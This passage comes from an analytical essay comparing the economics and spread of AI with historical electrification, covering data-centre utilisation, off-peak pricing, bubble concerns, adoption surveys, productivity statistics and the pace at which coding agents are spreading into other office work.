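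- at 26 per cent, Chicago's load factor in 1898: $3.51 + 8 cents = $3.59

The four companies' results don't give a load factor. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that customers were "gobbling" up new capacity almost as fast as the company installed it. His remark describes how much capacity Amazon has sold, not how heavily customers use it. A customer who reserves chips for a year pays for them even when they are idle, as a factory paid a demand charge.

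The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published unusually good figures in its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). Over 24 hours in February 2025, its service used an average of 226.75 server nodes, with eight chips each, and a maximum of 278. That is a load factor of 82 per cent, three times Chicago's. DeepSeek also moved some nodes from inference to research and training at night, which would make the load factor of its whole stock of chips higher still. These figures cover one company on one day, and they count a node as in use regardless of how much of its capacity is in use.

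Training is well suited to idle hours because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. A large training run can also keep its own chips busy day and night. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run on about 16,000 chips that spent more than 90 per cent of a 54-day period in productive training. However, the chips did only 38 to 43 per cent of the arithmetic they could theoretically have done, partly because of delays in moving data from memory and between chips. Only the share of time spent in productive training resembles a load factor, but people call both kinds of figure "utilisation", which makes comparisons between companies unreliable.

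AI companies also offer discounts to customers who can wait, as power companies offered discounts to some daytime customers. Amazon began selling spare computing capacity cheaply in 2009, on condition that it could take the capacity back at short notice. In 2024 OpenAI and then Anthropic started charging half price for batches of requests that they could take up to 24 hours to answer. In February 2025 DeepSeek cut its prices by up to 75 per cent between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, but it dropped the discount that September.

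DeepSeek charged a true off-peak price. The batch discounts are harder to interpret, because a company that can delay requests can also group them more efficiently, which lowers its costs at any hour. A company that is short of chips all day has less reason to lower its prices at night.

AI agents might help fill the quiet hours, since a programmer can leave one working overnight. But if most people start agents in the morning and wait for the results, agents will add to the daytime peak. The companies that run the agents have hourly records that would show which is happening, but have not published them.

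Data centres have an advantage over Edison's power stations because they can serve customers in distant time zones. Edison's current could travel only about a mile and a half economically, so all his customers wanted light at the same time of day. A data centre in Virginia can answer questions from India while most Americans are asleep. Its owner can therefore benefit from demand that peaks at different times in different places, unless laws or contracts require the data to stay in one country.

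### Electricity demand

Data centres are large customers of the power industry. They used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Wang and Chen report an International Energy Agency projection that they could use 950 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of about 108 million kilowatts. The agency also projects that data centres focused on AI will grow faster than data centres in general.

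Utilities have to plan for peak demand as well as average demand, and the data on peaks are poor. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi and colleagues), written for the US Department of Energy, converted its energy projections into power demand by assuming that data centres use half of their capacity on average.

### Bubble or durable investment?

In autumn 2026, investors worried about how much AI companies were spending on data centres. According to D'Innocenzio, Alphabet's shares fell steeply on 29 October, the day after the company reported weaker growth than analysts had expected and said it had used more cash.

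A fall in prices does not prove that there was a bubble. In the usual economic definition, which Wang and Chen discuss, a bubble is the part of a price that expected future income cannot justify. A data centre that will earn $10 million a year for ten years is worth $67 million to investors who want an 8 per cent return. If someone pays $90 million for it, hoping to sell it for $100 million next year, the extra $23 million is a bubble. Future income is hard to know, and for AI it depends on demand, competition and how long the chips last.

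People who see a bubble can point to capital spending that has grown faster than the cash coming in. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. They can also point to companies that invest in their own customers. If a cloud company puts $10 billion into an AI developer, and the developer spends it all on that company's cloud services, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue even though no one outside the arrangement has paid for AI. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sells computing to OpenAI. OpenAI also has paying users, so the revenue isn't fictitious, but it is a less reliable measure of demand.

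The main evidence that the investment will last is sales and profits. Google Cloud's operating profit tripled in a year, to $11.1 billion. Amazon's shares fell by 7 per cent in late trading on the day it announced its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years, so investors were evidently worried about more than a lack of customers. The largest spenders also have profitable older businesses, unlike the British companies that bought Brush licences in 1882.

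In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter try to work out what companies must be expecting. They argue that the five largest American technology firms, which spent $380 billion in 2025 and planned about twice as much for 2026, risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. In their model, the investment makes sense if there is a good chance of a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This is a useful measure of the companies' optimism, but buyers were similarly optimistic when they placed orders with the Brush companies.

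Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They consider the large infrastructure companies fairly well supported by revenue, and are more doubtful about privately owned model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects. Judging these groups separately seems better than giving one verdict on AI as a whole, but they were writing in May 2026. Since then Alphabet has had negative free cash flow for two quarters in a row, so even the strongest companies now depend more on lenders and shareholders. Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares.

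### What others could use

Later uses can already share much of this equipment. The same chip can be used to answer a question about recipes and then to write computer code. This fits version (c) much better than the early streetcars did, because they had separate powerhouses. Microsoft buys equipment that it can switch between uses, a strategy it calls "fungible". Sharing has limits, because training a large model requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, which many inference jobs don't need.

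If demand for AI disappointed, the chips' owners would probably first use them to offer AI at lower prices. Uses that are not worth paying for now might be worth it at a fifth of the price. Scientists could also use the chips to simulate weather or molecules, and film studios could use them to produce visual effects. The chips would be little help with a bank's ordinary record-keeping, which runs better on general-purpose processors. A flood of second-hand chips would also hurt the companies that make new ones, as the Brush licensees' unwanted dynamos hurt dynamo makers in Britain.

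AI data centres could house ordinary cloud computing, although their owners would have paid for more cooling than it needs. A data centre's grid connection might be worth more than the building, at least where other businesses are waiting for power. A factory could take over the connection, but only if its owner wanted a factory there.

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is a precedent for overbuilding that hurt investors but later benefited society. Companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt after 2000, but the cable later carried web traffic and video at low cost. Cable could lie unused for five years and still work as well as when it was new, whereas a chip left idle for that long would be close to the end of its accounting life.

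## What electrification suggests about the speed and order of AI's spread

Data centre owners need AI to spread fairly quickly. Electric motors took about 35 years from their first use in a factory to supply half of factories' driving power, and chips that last six years would need replacing five times in that period. But how fast electricity spread depends on the use and on what counts as spreading.

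| Stage | Electricity in the United States | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First mass use | Light, 1880s | ChatGPT, within months of its release in November 2022 |
| Regular use | Light in 3% of homes in 1899 and 44% in 1922; motors drove 11% of factory machinery in 1904 and 53% in 1919 | 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs by spring 2026 |
| Redesign of work | Unit drive became usual after the First World War | Mostly in software, and mostly at AI companies |
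| Faster productivity growth | Factories, 1920s | Not clearly visible by late 2026 |

AI spread far faster than electric light in the first stage. Pearl Street had 231 customers after four months, while ChatGPT had about 100 million users after two. OpenAI, unlike Edison, could rely on internet connections that its customers already had.

### Wide use and shallow use

The 45 per cent figure comes from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, and is up from 33 per cent in mid-2024. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare AI's adoption with that of earlier technologies, counting from what they consider the first usable product.

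| Technology | Starting point | Workers using it for their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | First mass-market machines, 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | Opening to commerce, 1995 | 42% after 6 years |
| Generative AI | OpenAI's GPT-2 model, 2019 | 45% after 7 years |

Counting from GPT-2's release, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer. But few office workers could have done anything useful with GPT-2. Counting from ChatGPT's release, AI took only three and a half years to spread as far. AI also had an advantage over the personal computer, because employers in 1984 had to buy each worker an expensive machine, and by 2022 they had already bought them.

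The choice of starting date matters even more for electricity. Esposito and Zhang count from 1896, with the power line from Niagara Falls, so electric service takes 26 years to reach the share of homes that the internet reached in five. If we count from Pearl Street, it took 40 years.

Many surveys count a person who asks a chatbot one question a month as a user. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of people doing each task who use AI for it. According to the St. Louis Fed's column on the research, that share is at least a fifth for more than 40 per cent of tasks, but at least half for fewer than 3 per cent. An electrified house in 1922 probably used electric light in every room, whereas most jobs that use AI are more like the wealthy homes of the 1890s, which had electric light in the parlour and gas everywhere else.

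The same survey programme asks how much time people save. By Poleg's summary, nearly four in ten employed adults used generative AI for work in the previous week, and the shares of working hours that AI assists and saves are both rising slowly. A rough calculation shows why this might not appear in national statistics. If 40 per cent of workers use AI for a tenth of their hours, and it saves a fifth of that time, then:

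time saved = 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of all working hours

Even if workers put every saved minute into producing more, output per hour would rise by only about 0.8 per cent in total. Over three years, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

### What has happened to productivity

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. AI may still have had an effect, because growth might have been slower without it, and the J-curve would hide some early gains. But growth has not yet approached the rate of the 1920s, when output per hour in American factories rose by 5.6 per cent a year.

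Comparisons between industries are more encouraging. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI was the cause. Software and finance firms adopt new technology early and may have been improving for other reasons. An Atlanta Fed working paper from March 2026, summarised by TechInformed, also found gains in output per worker that varied by sector, and projected that they would strengthen during the year.

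Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave an AI tool for email, meetings and writing to a random half of several thousand office workers. The tool saved the average worker who received it more than an hour a week on email but did not noticeably reduce time in meetings. Workers can change how they answer email on their own, but they need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds that the experiment gave limited evidence of any change in the amount or mix of work people did. The experiment tested an early office assistant, so it is weak evidence about agents that can finish a whole job.

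Johnston and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that large gains in writing code only partly carried through to finished software. People still had to do the later steps. The pattern was similar in the cotton mills Damron studied, where most of the advantage went to mills that had switched over completely.

Employment records can rule out a large and sudden shock. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden 50 per cent gain in AI's efficiency would cut paid working hours by about 4.6 per cent at first. Payroll data to early 2026 show no such fall. If the same gain were spread over seven years, hours would dip by only about 0.2 per cent, too little to detect in the statistics. The data therefore fit slow diffusion and no effect equally well.

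### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. They call it a "normal technology", meaning that we should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies, including electricity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides AI's spread into four steps: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each step has its own speed limit, and faster progress in the models does not remove the limits on the other steps.

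Suppose a hospital takes twelve months to introduce a new system for ordering tests. Programmers write the software in three months. The other nine go on safety checks, training staff, and getting the wards, the laboratory and the billing office to agree on one procedure. If AI cuts the programming to a week, the project still takes more than nine months.

Pearl Street faced a limit of this kind in 1882. The fire insurers had only one expert to inspect all the wiring, and a better dynamo would not have sped up his inspections.

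Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not causing the delay, because earlier software had already dealt with much of the easy work. In some fields, the gains may cancel out. If lawyers on both sides can produce twice as many documents, each side has twice as many to read.

Some of their evidence has aged. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. Use of these models then rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which removed the obstacle of having to pick a model from a menu by choosing for the user. Their figures on doctors also predate the current models. In an American Medical Association survey, 11 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023 and 12 per cent in 2024.

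The gap in AI use between Europe and the United States provides better support. Businesses in both places can buy many of the same models, yet American workers use AI considerably more. Bick and colleagues attribute an important part of the gap to differences in workers and in the mix of firms. Adoption is also correlated with firms' management practices and with whether employers encourage it. These factors would matter much less if model capability set the pace of adoption.

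### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI can do some of the work needed to adopt it, which a dynamo could not. To reorganize factories around electric power, manufacturers had to wait for engineers to work out unit drive, for toolmakers to build motors into lathes and for managers to learn a new layout. AI can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, draft new procedures, teach the staff and help with research for the next model. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI could take the role of skilled workers in earlier transitions, who figured out how to use a new technology in unfamiliar settings.

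Reorganising office work also costs less than rebuilding a factory. A manager can drop a new workflow he dislikes, but a manufacturer who had torn out his line shafts could not easily put them back. Johnston and colleagues think this lower cost of experimenting may help new methods spread faster than they did with electricity. All of them worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, but their point about cost seems right.

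The research organisation METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and possibly faster towards the end. At that rate, agents would progress from tasks that take an eight-hour day to tasks that take a 40-hour week in about 16 months, or 2.3 doublings.

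People are also handing over larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need to complete requests made to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. These figures don't measure how well Codex did the work. The median OpenAI researcher's AI tools produced more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. That is a huge increase in use, though agents also produce tokens when they make no progress.

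In May 2026 Google said that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from one prompt for about $900. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues noted that the "one prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the prompt or the code. But they also accepted the growing evidence that agents could work for very long periods on some kinds of task with little or no help. Both sides therefore expect agents to become much more capable, but they disagree about the hospital's other nine months.

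Those who expect fast diffusion would say that AI can shorten those months too, by drafting the safety documents, tutoring each nurse and simulating the new procedure. If that halved the nine months, the whole project would take under five. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits are outside the AI system, and that some should be. A regulator may want to watch how a system performs on real patients for six months, and better software wouldn't shorten that period. They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, though they admit that such AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

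New firms can adopt a technology without having to change an old organisation. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20 per cent more firms starting up in the industries where AI helps founders most. Similarly, most of the North Carolina cotton mills that opened after 1919 used electricity from the start. But new firms need time to become a large part of the economy. American firms that first hired workers in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of people on payrolls by 1998, twenty years into the computer era.

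The RAND report is itself a small example of how the work divides. Language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed them and checked and revised the text through many versions, with comments from about two dozen people. The drafting was probably quick, but the checking still depended on people who had other work to do.

On present evidence, AI is likely to spread through work faster than electricity did, because the equipment is already on people's desks and trying a new method takes little time or money. It could spread much faster in software, where AI's developers also use it. There is less reason to expect this in hospitals, courts or power stations, where approval and liability take up much of the time. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a 2026 forum post, gives reason for caution even about software, because it describes bottlenecks that remain despite a step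 change in coding agents since November 2025.

### Does the first use predict the next?

In 1890, the typical electric light customer wanted a little electricity in the evening and would pay 20 cents a kilowatt-hour for it. That customer was a poor guide to the largest later ones, factories and streetcars, which needed a great deal of electricity, much of it in the daytime, at about a cent a kilowatt-hour. Lighting was a better guide to revenue, because it still brought in the most money in 1917. Radio's first use was also a poor guide to its later use, since Marconi's private messages did not point to broadcasting.

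The possible uses of electricity were known early. Edison's canvassers had counted the elevators and sewing machines in lower Manhattan two years before he sold any current there. But they could not have known which uses would grow, or when, because that depended on four developments that the lamp did not determine.

Electricity was too expensive for most factories at 20 cents but affordable at 1 cent. AI's prices have fallen much faster. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cheapest model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. For a company sorting a million long emails, at 5,000 tokens each, the bill falls from $100,000 to $350. The first price would probably have been too much to pay just to tidy an archive. Agents push the cost of each job back up, because they use far more tokens.

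**Idle capacity.** Data centre owners have had less reason than power companies did to look for off-peak uses, because they have been selling new capacity almost as soon as it is ready. Their customers may have more capacity to spare. If a company pays a fixed price for an AI subscription, an employee can try the tool on another task at no extra cost, much as a family with lamp sockets could try an iron.

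Electric motors and irons depended on complementary inventions, namely Sprague's improvements to the motor and a convenient plug for the iron. Codex has similar additions: "skills", which are reusable instructions for a particular job, such as laying out a team's monthly report, and plugins, which connect it to other programs. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly users who used a skill rose from 5.4 per cent on 1 March 2026 to 26.6 per cent on 11 June.

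One sign of reorganised work is a person supervising several agents at once. In a week of June 2026, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at the same time, compared with 10.7 per cent of users at OpenAI. More than a quarter of the OpenAI users had five or more running at once at some point.

Prices and complementary inventions are moving in the same direction as they did for electricity, but redesign has barely begun outside the AI companies, and there is little idle capacity.

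### From coding to other office work

The spread of coding agents to other office work is a good test of whether coding predicts where AI will spread next, because OpenAI designed Codex for programmers and can see who uses it now. If coding does predict this, other occupations should adopt Codex later, beginning with those most like programming.

That is roughly what happened inside OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues measured what share of each group's AI output came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. In January 2026 engineers got more than half of theirs from Codex, while lawyers and recruiters got almost none. The lawyers' and recruiters' share reached about 20 per cent by early April and about 75 per cent within a month.

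Adoption has followed the same order at other organisations but is much less advanced. By June, Codex produced 26.8 per cent of the average engineer's AI output, 15.2 per cent of the average data analyst's and 1.9 per cent of the average lawyer's. Data analysts presumably come second because much of their work already involves code. People in sales, marketing and recruiting often used Codex to produce documents.

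OpenAI's lawyers are a poor guide to lawyers elsewhere, because the company doesn't limit its employees' use, ran training sessions during those months, and has the people who built the product on staff. OpenAI was also changing Codex at the time, adding desktop apps, free access and an update for office work. The order of adoption may therefore reflect which customers OpenAI chose to serve first, as well as which work suits an agent.

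The measure also exaggerates the change. A lawyer might get twenty chat answers of 500 tokens each, then have Codex reorganise one folder of contracts using 90,000 tokens. Codex would account for 90 per cent of her AI output that day, even if she spent most of it on the telephone.

The first use of AI agents, programming, seems to predict the next ones only when they closely resemble it. Programming suits agents because the material is digital, the work divides into parts, and a programmer can run the result to see whether it works. Spreadsheets and data analysis share most of those features. A contract is digital too, but nobody can run it, and its mistakes may come out years later in court. If coding came first because it is easy to check, progress should slow as agents move into work like drafting contracts.

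ChatGPT usage in mid-2024 also would not have pointed to coding agents as a major source of revenue, because requests for help with writing far outnumbered technical ones.

### Why the history gives no date

Electricity's timetable doesn't give a reliable year for AI's spread, because the result depends on where each count starts. Electric motors supplied half of the mechanical power in factories by 1919, which was 36 years after a factory first used one, or 23 years after the Niagara Falls plant began sending power to Buffalo. AI's spread could be dated from the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012, GPT-2 in 2019 or ChatGPT in 2022.

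| Electricity's timetable | AI starts in 2012 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 2035 | 2042 | 2045 |
| 36 years | 2048 | 2055 | 2058 |

Projections of AI's spread based on the same event in the electrification of the same country range from 2035 to 2058. Using the electrification of homes would give other dates, and using Britain would give later ones, since fewer than 6 per cent of British homes had wiring in 1919.

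Even with the right starting point, we can't tell from one case which delays are typical of general-purpose technologies and which were specific to electricity, such as those caused by the price of copper, the war or the long life of a steam engine. Adding steam and computers helps a little, but each technology needed a different kind of change, and there is no obvious reason why these changes should take equally long. The IMF (2025) describes steam as moving workers into factories, electrification as rearranging production lines, and computers as changing how firms are administered.

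Expert surveys have not produced a stable date either. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median forecast for when machines would automate all jobs moved from 2164 to 2116 in one year. The same researchers expected machines that could outperform humans at every task by 2047. They evidently thought it would take another 69 years to put such machines to work, which is a stronger belief in slow diffusion than Narayanan and Kapoor have expressed.

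The history is more useful for deciding what to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor's position would gain support if agents kept improving for several years while the share of tasks for which most people use AI stayed near 3 per cent, or if gaps persisted between firms with access to the same models. The opposing position would gain support if that share rose to 20 or 30 per cent within two or three years, if lawyers outside OpenAI changed over as quickly as those inside it, or if hospitals and banks put new systems into routine use much faster than they once did.

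Sarma and colleagues suggest two other triggers for rethinking slow timelines: agents that complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. These would matter most to people who doubt that AI will become so capable. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both and still expect slow diffusion, so only a change in how other industries work would count strongly against their view. They could easily explain another hundred million ChatGPT users, but would find it hard to explain several years of productivity growth above 3 per cent, led by the industries that use AI most.
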